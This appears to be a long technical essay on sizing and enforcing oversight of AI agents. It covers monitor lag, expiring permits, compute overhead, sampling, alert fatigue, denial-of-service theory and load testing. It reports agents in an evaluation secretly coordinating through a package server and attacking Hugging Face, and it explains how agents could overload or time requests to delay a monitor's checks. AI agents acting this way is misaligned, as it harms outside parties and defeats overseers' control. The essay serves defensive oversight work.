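| Read a file in the agent's own folder | Let it proceed and review it later | It changes nothing |
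| Edit code in a repository | Let it proceed while the lag is short | The repository keeps the earlier version |
| Send an email | Keep it in an outbox for five minutes | Someone can cancel it until then |
| Permanently delete a database table | Hold it until there is a verdict | Nobody can undo it |

An action is reversible in practice only if the review finishes while the action can still be undone. If the outbox holds each email for five minutes and the monitor lags by at most two, at least three minutes remain to cancel an email after the monitor finds a problem. If the lag grows to six minutes, the outbox sends emails before the monitor checks them, so the gateway should hold them until the check is done. A backlog limit therefore also determines which actions the gateway can safely allow before review.

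Operators can make more actions reversible. A database can keep a deleted table's contents for a week, and a payment system can hold the day's transfers until evening. A late reviewer can then restore the table or cancel a transfer, though these measures use more storage and delay some legitimate work.

The grading should depend on fixed rules about the tool and the data, since an agent may be wrong about what it can undo. Some actions also become harder to reverse with time. Undoing a code change is easy in the first minute but may take days once other agents have built on it. Reading a file changes nothing, but if an agent reads customer records and then sends them elsewhere, nobody can recall the copies. The gateway should therefore restrict what an agent can send after reading such files.

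### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

OpenAI's most serious alerts concern a likely violation of a critical security boundary. Under the 30-minute rule described earlier, staff who receive one are expected to pause the activity unless they can show that the alert is false, so they should also pause when the evidence is unclear.

The time limit prevents an alert from sitting unanswered while staff discuss it, but it does not pause the activity by itself. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses* reports that staff are "required" to pause the activity, slightly stronger than OpenAI's "expected". In both accounts people carry out the pause, and OpenAI does not describe an automatic one. If nobody answers the alert, the activity could presumably continue.

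The rule can also stop a lot of legitimate work if many alerts are false. Five investigators who need 15 minutes for each alert can clear ten in half an hour. If 30 alerts arrive together, the investigators would have to pause 20 activities, even if every alert is false.

The 30 minutes begin only when staff receive an alert. If the monitor has fallen behind and has not yet examined the activity, staff have no alert to investigate. OpenAI separately requires monitoring for all reinforcement-learning training and evaluations in which models at least as capable as its Sol model use tools. That prevents a run from starting without monitoring, but OpenAI does not specify how far behind the monitoring may fall before a run has to stop.

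After its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI imposed a much broader pause on its frontier models in research clusters, wherever they could run code or use tools with internet access. It restored a limited way to run code fairly quickly, but examined each workload before letting it resume. OpenAI gave priority to safety and alignment work, and by 18 August a significant number of workloads were still waiting to move to more secure systems. OpenAI says that meeting the new security standards involved "great cost and delays" to its research.

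### Permits that expire unless the monitor keeps up

An expiring permit can set the limit that an alert rule lacks. With the one-minute permits described earlier, an agent loses access to its tools if a control program stops renewing its permit. The operator can have the program renew the permit only if the monitor has reviewed everything the agent did more than two minutes ago.

If the monitor runs short of capacity, the permits expire even if nobody notices the shortage. An agent can continue only while its oldest unreviewed action is no older than *L* + *T*, where *L* is the lag allowed at renewal and *T* is the length of the permit. With a two-minute lag allowed at renewal and a one-minute permit, the limit is three minutes. At a combined 120 actions a minute, the agents can have at most 360 unreviewed actions, even if the monitor fails completely just after a renewal.

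The gateway has to enforce the permit's expiry using its own clock. If the agent's program checked it instead, a fault in that program could let the agent carry on. Processes that an agent has already started may not need the gateway, so a control program on the agent's machine should freeze them when the permit expires.

Short permits can also stop agents by accident. If each renewal has a 1% chance of failing, an agent that needs 480 renewals in an eight-hour day will almost certainly lose its permit at least once. If the control program makes three independent attempts each minute, the chance falls to about one in 2,000 a day. During a network overload the attempts are not independent, because the same congestion can block all three. Renewals therefore need reserved network capacity, but only a little, because they are very small.

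An operator can issue permits that last for different lengths of time depending on the action. An agent might have a one-hour permit to read files, a ten-minute permit to edit code and a one-minute permit to send payments. If the monitor falls behind, the agent soon loses the ability to send payments but can continue with work that is easier to undo. This limits the damage from both an unnoticed monitor failure and a brief fault in the permit system.

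Some agents are dangerous to stop halfway through a task. An agent stopped while moving customer records between databases could leave each database with only some of the records. Its permit should cover one complete batch, after which the agent must wait for a renewal. If a batch takes 15 minutes, the operator must either accept that the agent may work that long without a new permit or divide the move into smaller batches.

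The control program should also restore permits gradually after an outage. If 300 agents all get their permits back in the same second, their requests could overload the monitor again. The program can restore permits to ten agents at a time, waiting until the monitor's lag is back under two minutes before restoring the next ten.

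## How much capacity does oversight need?

An operator rarely has to slow agents down if the monitor has enough capacity for a busy day. The capacity needed depends mainly on how much compute it takes to review an hour of agents' work compared with doing the work. In August 2026, OpenAI estimated that its monitoring uses roughly 20% of the inference compute it covers, meaning compute for running models rather than training them.

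### From overhead to reserve

Call the overhead *h*. If the agents use an amount *A* of compute, reviewing all their work takes *hA*, and the two together take (1 + *h*)*A*. Oversight's share of the total is therefore

*h* / (1 + *h*)

With *h* at 0.20, the monitor's share of the cluster is 16.7%, or a sixth. On a cluster of 1,200 accelerators, the agents get 1,000 and the monitor gets 200. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* describes the overhead as a fifth of a cluster. A fifth of this cluster would be 240 accelerators, enough for an overhead of 25%.

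The formula covers only the compute that the monitor reviews. If a training run spends half its compute on inference and half on adjusting the model, a 20% overhead on inference adds 10% to the run's total compute. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that OpenAI did not say what share of its total compute it monitors, so outsiders can't calculate the total overhead.

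A sixth of the cluster is also too little in practice, because it only matches the average load. Suppose agents take 100 actions a minute on average and the monitor can review exactly 100. In a minute with 80 actions and no backlog, the monitor is idle part of the time and can't save the unused capacity for later. In a minute with 120, it falls 20 actions behind. Because the backlog can't drop below zero but has no upper limit, the average lag keeps growing over time.

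The monitor therefore needs spare capacity. For it to be busy only a fraction *u* of the time, the reserve must be *h*/*u* per unit of the agents' compute, or *h* / (*u* + *h*) of the total. Keeping the reserve 80% busy raises its share from 16.7% to 20%, so eWeek's figure of one fifth is reasonable after all, though for a different reason.

The table shows the benefit of the spare capacity for a check that takes three seconds on average. It uses the same assumptions about random arrivals and varying lengths as the earlier example of a monitor and its agents on one server.

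| Time the reserve is busy | Share of all compute, *h* = 0.20 | Mean wait with one server | Mean wait with ten servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 16.7% | Grows without limit | Grows without limit |
| 90% | 18.2% | 27 s | 2.0 s |
| 80% | 20% | 12 s | 0.6 s |
| 60% | 25% | 4.5 s | under 0.1 s |

Large operators need proportionally less spare capacity, because with more servers, at least one is more likely to be free when a check arrives. If the verdict is due within ten seconds, a three-second check can wait at most seven. About half of checks wait longer than that with one server that is 80% busy, compared with about 0.4% with ten equally busy servers. A small company with a single monitoring server may therefore have to keep it idle half the time, or let urgent checks go ahead of reviews that can wait.

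Bursts of checks make these waits longer, but the operator can lend the spare capacity to agents at quieter times, as described earlier.

### What developers have measured

Anthropic has published the compute overhead of its Constitutional Classifiers at several stages of their development. These classifiers monitor conversations for attempts to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the first version added 23.7% to compute costs and cut the success rate of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards) from 86% to 4.4%.

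That version examined questions and answers separately, so attackers could use wording whose meaning was clear only when the two were read together, such as calling dangerous chemicals "food flavorings". Anthropic then built a classifier that examines both sides of the conversation together. It cut successful attacks by more than half but increased compute by 50%.

The latest version adds about 1% overhead. A probe, a very small classifier that reads the model's internal activity, screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a check that uses more compute. The probe needs little extra compute because the model has already computed the activity it reads. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports an overhead more than 40 times lower than that of the 50% classifier and eight times lower than that of a two-stage system without probes. These figures imply that splitting the check into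 two stages cut the overhead from 50% to about 10%, and that the probe accounted for most of the further reduction to about 1%.

In separate experiments, Anthropic tested a monitor that adds only as much compute as one of the model's many layers. It detected slightly more than a standalone classifier, which had a compute overhead of about 25%. The researchers warn that the comparison used prompts written to attack other classifiers, and that people should try to defeat the new monitor before anyone relies on the result.

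A model can read a written safety policy and reason about whether content breaks it. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) puts this work at up to 16% of total compute in some recent launches. If safety reasoning takes 16 of every 100 units of compute, the other work takes 84, so the overhead on that work is 16/84, or about 19%.

| Monitoring | What it examines | Published figure | Extra compute per 100 units of other work |
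|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August 2026 | Agents' actions, reasoning and whole sequences of activity | About 20% of monitored inference | 20 |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | Content covered by safety policies | Up to 16% of total compute | Up to 19 |
| Anthropic, first version | Questions and answers separately | 23.7% | 23.7 |
| Anthropic, combined classifier | Questions and answers together | 50% | 50 |
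| Anthropic, two stages with a probe | Questions and answers together | About 1% | 1 |

The developers reported these figures themselves, and for different tasks, so the 1% does not mean that OpenAI could monitor its agents with a twentieth of the compute. OpenAI's system uses 20% even though it starts with classifiers that need little compute to inspect every token. Its later stages look for data theft, destructive behaviour, unauthorised access and attempts to defeat safeguards, often across many steps. That presumably takes much more reading than judging one exchange about weapons.

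OpenAI also says that the cost varies substantially between workloads, so other operators should measure *h* on their own agents, including how often the monitor rereads the same text. If an agent takes 100 steps of equal length, a monitor that reads the whole trajectory after every step reads 1 + 2 + ... + 100, or 5,050 steps' worth of text. Reading it only after every tenth step reduces this to 550, about a ninth as much, but the monitor may not see a harmful step until the agent has taken nine more. The stored results described earlier avoid most of this rereading.

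Oversight needs storage as well as compute. In *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) give the example of a bank that uses agents to sign up new clients and would find it too expensive to record every model call, reasoning step and tool call. A collector that writes 10 megabytes a second produces 864 gigabytes a day, so the bank would need about 78 terabytes to keep records for 90 days. Srikumar and Nguyen suggest recording less detail, which reduces the cost of storage and review but leaves gaps in the records.

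### High coverage in one place and none in another

In March 2026, OpenAI reported that it monitored 99.9% of its internal coding agents' traffic with its most capable models, and sent the more serious cases to people for review within 30 minutes. The remaining 0.1% came mainly from unusual or local set-ups that weren't connected to the monitoring, rather than from a lack of capacity. In August, OpenAI wrote that before the Hugging Face incident it had monitored "a significant majority" of internal coding agent usage. The two statements may be based on different measures, and OpenAI has not published a newer percentage.

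A coverage figure of 99.9% also depends on which actions the operator counts. If a company monitored 99.9% of its coding agents' actions, but those were only half of all its agents' actions and nobody monitored the rest, coverage of all actions would be about 50%.

The Hugging Face incident began in such a gap. In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit software flaws, with some of its usual safeguards turned off. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluator METR, describes tens of thousands of agents running in parallel, each supposedly isolated from the others. METR found that about 1,200 of them communicated through an improvised message board on an internal software-package server, and that about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face.

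OpenAI says its monitors of agents' reasoning "did not run on the evaluations in this incident", so by its account the large number of agents did not overwhelm them. OpenAI explains in its technical report that it had focused this monitoring on internal coding rather than research work. METR did not set out to confirm OpenAI's report, so this explanation rests on the company's own account. OpenAI doesn't say whether the cost of monitoring influenced its choice of what to cover.

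On 27 June, ordinary security monitoring raised an alert about network scanning, which led staff to an ExploitGym run that was using the package server as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. After the server failed on 4 July, OpenAI rebuilt it, and the evaluations resumed on 7 July. The attack on Hugging Face started four days later. More compute for the monitor would not have changed the decision in June, because staff had already seen the evidence and underestimated how serious it was.

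OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have caught the activity and alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This estimate may be somewhat optimistic, because when OpenAI reviewed old runs after the incident, it used what the investigation had revealed to improve the monitor's ability to recognise this kind of behaviour.

### Capacity for investigations

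An investigation after an incident can need far more capacity than everyday monitoring. For METR's investigation, two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They had more than 70,000 messages and files from the board and about 1,300 extremely long transcripts. At 30 seconds per item, reading the board alone would have taken the three of them nearly five weeks full-time.

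The investigators gave most of the analysis to AI agents, at a cost of about $400,000 in model use. OpenAI set their rate limits unusually high so they could get through the material quickly. Under ordinary limits, the investigation would have taken longer or covered less, even with the same staff and budget. An operator can prepare by agreeing in advance how an investigator gets extra quota and which agents' work will pause to free the capacity.

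The investigation still needed human judgement despite the extra compute. The analysis agents wrote well over a thousand pages, more than the three investigators could check in full. One agent missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. METR also found that its main analysis model, GPT-5.6 Sol, often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. The same model had taken part in the attack, and although the investigators found no specific case of it lying, they were not confident that they would have noticed.

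OpenAI's review covered millions of rollouts, the records of individual attempts at a task. Review at that scale is practical only if it is automated, so an operator who relies on later review should reserve some capacity for it or accept that it may take weeks.

### Cheap filters before expensive checks

Developers have made their largest savings by putting a cheap filter in front of an expensive check. If the filter has an overhead of *h*₁, the expensive check has an overhead of *h*₂ on the work it reads, and the filter passes on a fraction *e* of the work, the total overhead is

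*h*₁ + *e* × *h*₂

*From catching bad words to understanding bad intent*, a United Nations University article, reports that Anthropic's probe passes about 5.5% of exchanges to a second stage. If that stage had the 50% overhead of the earlier classifier, it would add 2.75% overall. Anthropic's total overhead of about 1% suggests that the second stage is much smaller. The article also reports that a probe combined with a small classifier outperformed a larger classifier alone.

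The filter can raise many false alarms without annoying users, because the second stage clears most of them. Harmful actions that the filter misses matter more, because the second stage never checks them. If the filter flags 95% of harmful actions and the second stage catches 90% of those, the system catches 85.5%. A more sensitive filter would catch more harmful actions but also flag more harmless ones. If it flagged 20% of all actions instead of 5.5%, a second stage with a 50% overhead would add 10% to total compute.

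Filters also save much more on an average day than on a bad one. During an attack, or when a fault makes hundreds of agents behave oddly, the filter might send 40% of actions to the second stage. That is more than seven times the usual 5.5%, and it would come just when the second stage's verdicts mattered most. If the operator had sized the second stage for its usual load, a long backlog would build up. The reserve for the second stage should therefore depend on the worst hour the operator wants to cope with.

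OpenAI also saves capacity by running some safety reasoning after the user has received an answer. This lets the operator move reviews from busy periods to quiet ones, though it doesn't reduce the total amount of work.

### Reviewing a sample

A sample costs less still. With an overhead of 20%, reviewing a random tenth of agents' actions takes 2% of the agents' compute. If an agent takes *k* harmful actions, the monitor reviews a fraction *f* of all actions and recognises a harmful one with probability *r*, the chance of catching at least one is

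1 − (1 − *f* × *r*)ᵏ

If a monitor reads a random 10% of actions and recognises every harmful action it reads, it has a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵) of catching at least one of five harmful actions. If it recognises only 80% of the harmful actions it reads, the chance falls to 34%. For a single harmful action with perfect detection, the chance is 10%.

Sampling works well for faults that recur. If a badly written tool makes agents mishandle the same kind of record 20 times, a 10% sample finds at least one case 88% of the time, and the operator can then look for the rest. Sampling works badly for one-off harms, such as a deleted database. To have a 95% chance of catching at least one of five harmful actions, the monitor would have to review 45% of all actions, and catching one would not undo the other four.

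The formula also assumes that the monitor picks each action independently. Many operators prefer to sample whole runs so that the monitor can judge the steps together. But if all five harmful actions belong to one run, a 10% sample of runs has only a 10% chance of including it. Either way, agents should not be able to predict what the monitor will review.

Srikumar and Nguyen point to network security, where companies could not afford to record all their traffic, so they sampled it, for example by recording one packet in 1,000. A large data transfer contains so many packets that even this small sample will probably include some of them. But an agent may need only one action to do serious damage. If one in 1,000 of an agent's actions is sampled, the chance of catching at least one of five harmful actions is about 0.5%.

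The same article recommends monitoring high-stakes agents more heavily than others, which can improve coverage without increasing the number of reviews. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 actions are hard to reverse. A monitor that reviews a random 10% of all actions reads 100 and misses 45 of those 50 on average. If it instead reviews all 50 and 5% of the other 950, it reads about 98 actions and misses none of the hard-to-reverse ones, provided the operator has graded the actions correctly.

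### The people at the end of the queue

Filters and sampling reduce the number of alerts, but people still have to judge the rest. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that Anthropic's latest system flagged 0.05% of real traffic, compared with 0.38% for the first version. These systems block answers and do not send each case to a person, but in a system that did, a similarly small difference in the monitor's accuracy would greatly change how many reviewers were needed.

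Suppose agents take a million actions a day and each alert takes ten minutes to investigate. If the monitor flags 0.38% of actions, it produces 3,800 alerts a day, which would keep 80 people busy for eight hours. At 0.05%, it produces 500 alerts, which 11 people can handle. If ten of the million actions are harmful and the monitor flags all of them, 490 of those 500 alerts are false alarms. Staff who see that pattern for months may start to dismiss alerts too quickly.

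Security teams already struggle with the volume of alerts they have to review. Srikumar and Nguyen report that analysts face thousands a day, many of them false, and that 71% of staff in security operations centres experience burnout. Reviewing AI agents' decisions can also take more specialised knowledge than sorting security alerts. If an agent refuses a bank's client a loan, the reviewer needs to know enough about lending to tell whether the decision was defensible or discriminatory.

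People are also harder to add than servers. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic. Round-the-clock cover is expensive even when there are few alerts. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one reviewer on duty takes at least five people working 40 hours each, before allowing for holidays and illness.

An operator can use the review team's capacity to decide how many agents to run. If five reviewers can each handle 30 alerts a day and the monitor flags 0.05% of actions, the agents can take 300,000 actions a day before alerts start to pile up. Doubling the number of agents would require five more reviewers or a monitor that raises half as many alerts per action. Raising the alert threshold far enough would halve the alerts, but some of the lost alerts might have pointed to real problems.

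OpenAI is trying to depend less on quick human responses in the most urgent cases, which now fall under its 30-minute rule. OpenAI says in its technical report that it is working on a way to end evaluations automatically if the people it pages don't respond soon, and that it eventually wants fully automatic shutdown for severe problems. This would limit the harm when nobody is available. Staff would still have to investigate afterwards and decide whether the run could restart, so the number of false alarms would matter just as much.

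### Who decides the budget

Monitoring takes compute that a company could use for something else. According to The Next Web, an OpenAI spokesperson said that the cost of the new monitoring reflects internal research and that the company won't pass it on to customers. The monitors presumably compete with the company's own experiments for accelerators. Srikumar and Nguyen argue that companies currently choose what to monitor based on their engineering budgets, not the risks of each agent. They compare this to a hospital that chooses which patients to monitor based on the price of the sensors.

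An oversight budget expressed as a percentage can hide how much work is monitored. A company whose oversight uses 20% as much compute as the work it monitors can halve its oversight compute by monitoring half as much, and still truthfully report an overhead of 20%. A fixed budget covers a smaller share of the work as the agents use more compute. If 200 accelerators are enough to review the work of agents running on 1,000, coverage falls to 50% when the agents run on 2,000. It is safer to set the coverage and the longest acceptable lag first, calculate the capacity from them, and repeat the calculation whenever the number of agents changes.

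The budget can also change as the operator learns. When OpenAI launches a new model, it often starts with stricter policies and uses relatively large amounts of compute to apply them, then adjusts the policies as it understands the risks better. Similarly, a company that gives its agents a new tool could review every use for the first month, then move to a sample if the reviews find few problems.

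Research on making models behave as intended needs a budget separate from monitoring. It may produce monitors that are more accurate and use less compute in a year or two, but it doesn't help review the actions agents take today. If a company counts both as spending on safety, the total can grow while the share for monitoring shrinks.

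## What can be guaranteed, and how can the guarantee be checked?

An operator can make weaker or stronger promises about a monitor's access to shared resources. The weakest is eventual service, meaning every request gets its turn at some point. A time limit is stronger, since it requires every check to finish within, say, ten seconds. An enforced time limit is stronger still, because it holds even when agents try to prevent the check.

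| Promise | Example of a method | What can still make a check late |
|---|---|---|
| Eventual service | The server takes requests in order of arrival | A long queue |
| A time limit | The monitor has top priority, and agents are told to release locks within two seconds | An agent that keeps a lock |
| An enforced time limit | The monitor has top priority, and locks expire after two seconds | A false assumption about the system |

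### Denial of service between authorised users

The theory behind these promises comes from research in the 1980s and early 1990s on denial of service among programs that all had permission to use the same machine. Most people now use the term for outsiders flooding a website. Gligor (1984), in *A Note on Denial-of-Service in Operating Systems*, argued that no protection method of the time demonstrably solved the problem. He traced every case to a dependency between users, in which one can work properly only if another behaves.

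In *A Formal Specification and Verification Method*, Yu and Gligor (1988) define denial of service as one group of authorised users making a service unavailable to another group for longer than the intended and advertised waiting time. Under this definition, nobody can tell whether agents have denied service to a monitor unless the operator has stated how long the monitor may have to wait.

Some dependencies are legitimate. For example, a monitor that checks a customer table depends on the agents that change it because they share the table. Yu and Gligor call a dependency undesirable when it arises between users who don't intend to share anything, such as when an agent's tests use up the memory a collector needs. They recommend eliminating undesirable dependencies and, for legitimate ones, detecting and recovering from the delays they cause.

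They also argue that denial of service would remain a problem even if computing cost nothing, because users would still share a service when it had only one supplier or when they needed the same information. For example, a company's monitor still has to read the database that the agents change, however many machines the company buys.

The theory assumes that a process would have enough resources if it ran alone, according to *Availability Policies*, a set of lecture slides for the textbook *Computer Security: Art and Science*. If it wouldn't, the problem is overload, which no scheduling rule can fix.

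### Why a fair scheduler is not enough

Yu and Gligor's method guarantees a finite wait if three conditions hold. Fairness means that a user who repeatedly has the chance to proceed is not blocked forever. Simultaneity means that everything the user needs is eventually available at the same moment. The user agreement is a set of rules that users must follow when they call the service, such as releasing what they have acquired.

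Suppose 16 agents each hold one gigabyte on a machine with 16 gigabytes, and more agents are waiting. Each agent releases its memory after a minute. A monitor needs four free gigabytes at the same time to start. If the system gives each freed gigabyte to the next agent in line, every agent gets a fair turn, but four gigabytes are never free together, so the monitor never starts.

The system can meet the simultaneity condition by holding back freed memory until the monitor has enough. If the agents' turns are evenly staggered, a gigabyte comes free every 3.75 seconds and the monitor starts within 15 seconds. This works only if agents release their memory. If 13 of the 16 hang, at most three gigabytes can come free, and the monitor waits forever even though the system has allocated memory correctly.

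Yu and Gligor (1990), in *A specification and verification method for preventing denial of service*, argue that even if access is demonstrably fair, nobody can show that a system prevents denial of service without specifying the user agreements and simultaneity conditions. A service cannot supply these agreements by itself, because it does not control what users do elsewhere and because some agreements, such as a fixed order for taking locks, cover several services.

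An operator can either rely on users to keep the agreement or have separate code check each call before it reaches the service. Relying on AI agents is risky because an agent may overlook the rules in its prompt or have a reason to break them, and a hung agent can't follow any instruction. Cursor's agents held locks too long even after engineers had changed their prompts.

In the memory example, the operator could enforce the agreement by having the kernel kill any agent process that holds its gigabyte for more than a minute. The monitor would then wait about a minute at most, whatever the agents did. But a legitimate test that needed the memory for 70 seconds would fail.

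Baig (2003), in *Performance Analysis of an Application-Level Mechanism for Preventing Service Flooding*, studied Gligor's method for enforcing agreements in busy internet services. In heavy traffic, each client must get a ticket that states when it may use the service and how many requests it may send. A separate program checks the tickets and counts the requests. The issuing and checking both run on dedicated servers that can handle everything the network delivers, so a flood of requests cannot overwhelm them.

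In Baig's simulations, the average wait grew in proportion to the number of clients. If a monitor had to get its ticket the same way as 300 agents, its turn might come too late, so it would need a separate supply of tickets for times reserved for oversight.

The dedicated servers also help with a problem Meadows describes in *A Formal Framework and Evaluation Method for Network Denial of Service*. An attack can happen before a service has identified the caller, so rules about who may use the service come too late to stop it. Suppose a gateway has one processor core for verifying credentials and needs a millisecond for each. If 2,000 requests arrive each second, a queue forms, and the monitor gets no priority in it because the gateway has not yet identified the monitor. A separate network address that accepts only the monitor's machines would let the monitor avoid that queue.

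### From a finite wait to a stated limit

A finite wait can still be far too long. Millen (1992), in *A resource allocation model for denial of service*, describes systems that can also promise a maximum waiting time. *Availability Policies* expresses the difference in logical formulas, which amount to the following:

- **Finite wait:** for every process, in every state of the system, there is a later state in which the process runs.
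- **Maximum wait:** there is a number *M* such that every process, in every state of the system, runs again within time *M*.

A guarantee that every request's wait is finite still allows each request to wait longer than the one before, so to guarantee a maximum wait, the operator has to find one time limit that no request will exceed.

Millen's design depends on a protection base, the part of the system that allocates resources. *Availability Policies* says it cannot be tampered with or stopped from operating. The waiting limit applies only to processes that keep to the user agreement. For example, a monitor that asks for more memory than the machine has gets no guarantee.

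The slides calculate the limit for a simple system in which *n* processes take turns. Each process gets all the resources it needs, runs for as many short turns as it takes to finish, and then gives everything back. The longest time for all of them to run is

*n* × (*a* + ⌊*m* / *d* + 1⌋ × (*q* + *c*) + *e*)

- *a* is the time the system takes to allocate a process's resources, and *e* is the time it takes to recover them.
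- *m* is the longest time that any process needs its resources.
- *q* is the length of a full turn, and *d* is the shortest time a process can run before its turn ends.
- *c* is the time the system takes to assign the processor for each turn.
- The brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down to a whole number.

Suppose a process needs its resources for up to two seconds, every turn lasts a tenth of a second, assigning the processor takes a millisecond, and allocating and recovering resources take 50 milliseconds each. Each process then needs up to 21 turns and a total of 2.2 seconds. Every process has run within 47 seconds if there are 20 agents and a monitor, and within about 11 minutes if there are 300 agents and a monitor.

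Both figures are guarantees, but neither helps with a check due in ten seconds. Only four processes could take turns within that time. The response-time analysis described earlier gave a limit of six seconds for any number of agents, because the monitor had higher priority than the agents and would wait for at most one of their locks.

Millen also suggests probabilistic limits. An operator might promise that 99.9% of checks will start within ten seconds, which takes fewer resources than covering the rarest cases. This promise is much weaker if an agent is trying to avoid a check. *Availability Policies* points out that failures caused by an adversary are not random and may not fit any useful statistical model. Even if only one check in 1,000 is late on ordinary days, an agent that can cause an overload at a chosen moment may be able to delay the check it wants to avoid.

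### What a time limit takes for granted

Every time limit rests on assumptions about the system, and some of them are easy to overlook.

| Assumption | How it can become false | What the operator can do |
|---|---|---|
| Each action needs a limited amount of review | An agent submits a script of 50,000 lines | Have the gateway reject or split anything above a set length |
| Agents cannot change the scheduler's settings | An agent runs as the machine's administrator | Give agents accounts without those rights |
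| The calculation includes everything the monitor shares with agents | The monitor looks up addresses in a shared directory | Trace a check from start to finish and test it under load |
| No services wait for one another in a circle | An agent's request holds a place that the monitor needs to check that request | Give the monitor places of its own |
| The hardware and software work | A disk fails | Keep a spare and an alarm on another machine |

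Yu and Gligor's 1990 method requires that calls between services never form a loop. It also applies only when nothing fails, so a proof based on it does not cover a broken disk.

One false assumption can void the limit even if all the others are true. For example, before each check that is guaranteed to finish within six seconds, the monitor looks up the model server's address in the company's directory. The lookup usually takes a few milliseconds, so the operator left it out of the calculation. One morning, a faulty update makes 300 agents look up every address again before every call, and the monitor's lookup takes 20 seconds.

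The check now takes up to 26 seconds, but the gateway waits only 10, even though the scheduler still gives the monitor top priority, no agent holds a lock for more than two seconds, and every machine works. The monitor needs its own list of addresses, but the operator will probably learn that only from a test or an incident.

### Filling the machines on purpose

A proof covers every possible load if its assumptions are true. A load test can reveal a false assumption, but it covers only the loads that someone tried. An operator who needs a dependable limit should use both.

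In a load test, harmless programs take the place of agents and use as much of each resource as real agents could. It is best to fill one resource at a time first, so that a late check can be traced to the resource that caused it, and then to fill them all together. The test should include sudden bursts, very long items to review and repeated retries of refused calls. Throughout, the operator measures the monitor's lag and compares the number of records in storage with the number produced at the source.

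The test also has to run longer than buffers and stored copies can hide a failure. In OpenAI's 2024 outage, machines stored addresses for up to 20 minutes, which delayed the visible effects, so a ten-minute test could have missed them.

Suppose 3,000 checks run during the test and none is late. If the checks are independent and the load is typical, the operator can be 95% confident that no more than about 0.1% of checks are late under that load. At 120 actions a minute, about 170 checks a day could still be late. To lower the limit to 0.01%, the operator would need to run about 30,000 checks with none late.

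An overload test can interrupt real work, so operators may prefer to run it on a separate copy of the system. But the copy may have its own login service and address directory, in which case the test would miss the shared dependencies it is meant to find. OpenAI's trial on a test cluster also showed no problem before the outage. A reasonable compromise is to test often on the copy and once or twice a year on the real system, at a quiet time and with staff ready to stop the test.

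### Harmless events with a known answer

Between load tests, the operator can insert marked events, which are harmless actions that the monitor should flag. For example, one program might try to delete an empty table created for this purpose, while another times how long the alert takes. This time includes every step from the action to the alert, including the collector and every queue.

If the test program inserts a marked event every five minutes and the monitor should flag it within two, staff learn of a complete failure within seven minutes. At 120 actions a minute, these events add less than 0.2% to the actions the monitor reviews.

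Small losses take longer to detect. If the collector loses 5% of records at random, there is a 36% chance that 20 marked events in a row get through. It takes 59 marked events to have a 95% chance of losing at least one, which is nearly five hours if one is sent every five minutes. Counting all records at the source would reveal the loss sooner.

Marked events have to take the same route as agents' actions, with the same priority and a similar length. Otherwise, the test may measure a faster path than the one real actions take. The events should also look ordinary to the monitor, since a language model might treat an obvious test differently. Staff need a list of the events' serial numbers so that they don't pause real agents over a test, and they should check an alert against the list before dismissing it as one.

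A quick alert for an obvious deletion shows that the monitor is running on time, but it is little evidence that the monitor would detect a subtler harm. That ability needs a separate test.

### Measuring from outside

An overloaded system is unlikely to measure its own delays reliably. Yu and Gligor note that denial of service may not be visible outside the group that suffers it, so they consider system operators alone inadequate for detecting it. They propose a timer that starts with each request and runs for the maximum waiting time plus the longest time the service should take. If the timer runs out before the service finishes, the user has been denied service and can turn to another service.

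The timer should run on a machine that does not share processors, storage or a network with the agents. Otherwise the overload that delays the monitor may delay the alarm too. The monitor can send this machine a short message every minute, and the machine can alert staff when one fails to arrive. A failed network connection then also raises the alarm.

The measured lag also depends on when the action is timestamped. Suppose an agent acts at 10:00:00, but the collector doesn't timestamp the record until 10:00:40. If the monitor flags the action at 10:00:45, the logs show a lag of 5 seconds when the true lag is 45. For marked events, the outside machine can avoid this error by recording, on its own clock, when it triggered the action and when the alert arrived.

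### Rehearsing the stop

A rehearsal of the stop control under full load should measure the time from the operator's decision to the agent's last action. Suppose logging in takes eight seconds and the command takes two more to freeze the agent's processes. If a job the agent started on a second machine keeps changing files for another 40 seconds, the stop took 50 seconds, even though the screen shows that the agent stopped after ten.

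The operator should stop the test agent while it has a harmless job running on another machine and a tool call in progress. Records from that machine then show whether anything continued. The operator should also rehearse each way of stopping an agent with the others switched off, and at least once with the usual login service switched off.

Passing all these tests does not show that agents can never delay oversight. An agent might create a kind of load that nobody tested, and a new tool or shared service can invalidate old results. The operator should repeat the tests after every such change. The operator could also let a separate team try to delay the monitor on a test system. A month of failed attempts would be useful evidence, though weaker than a limit that the system enforces.

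### What the rules require

The main American catalogue of security measures, or controls, is *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Many of the controls contain blanks for an organisation to fill in, such as a time limit. NIST also publishes baselines, standard selections of controls for systems where a failure would have a low, moderate or high impact.

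NIST's control AU-5 covers logging failures. An organisation has to alert certain people within a time it chooses, and take any further actions it has decided on. Examples of these actions include overwriting the oldest records, shutting down the system and stopping record production, but NIST also allows an organisation to do nothing beyond the alert.

Optional additions to AU-5 are stricter. One requires the system to reject or delay network traffic when the volume exceeds what the log can store, which is a form of backpressure. Another requires a full or partial shutdown if logging fails and there is no other way to log. A third requires a backup logging system, which may record less than the main one.

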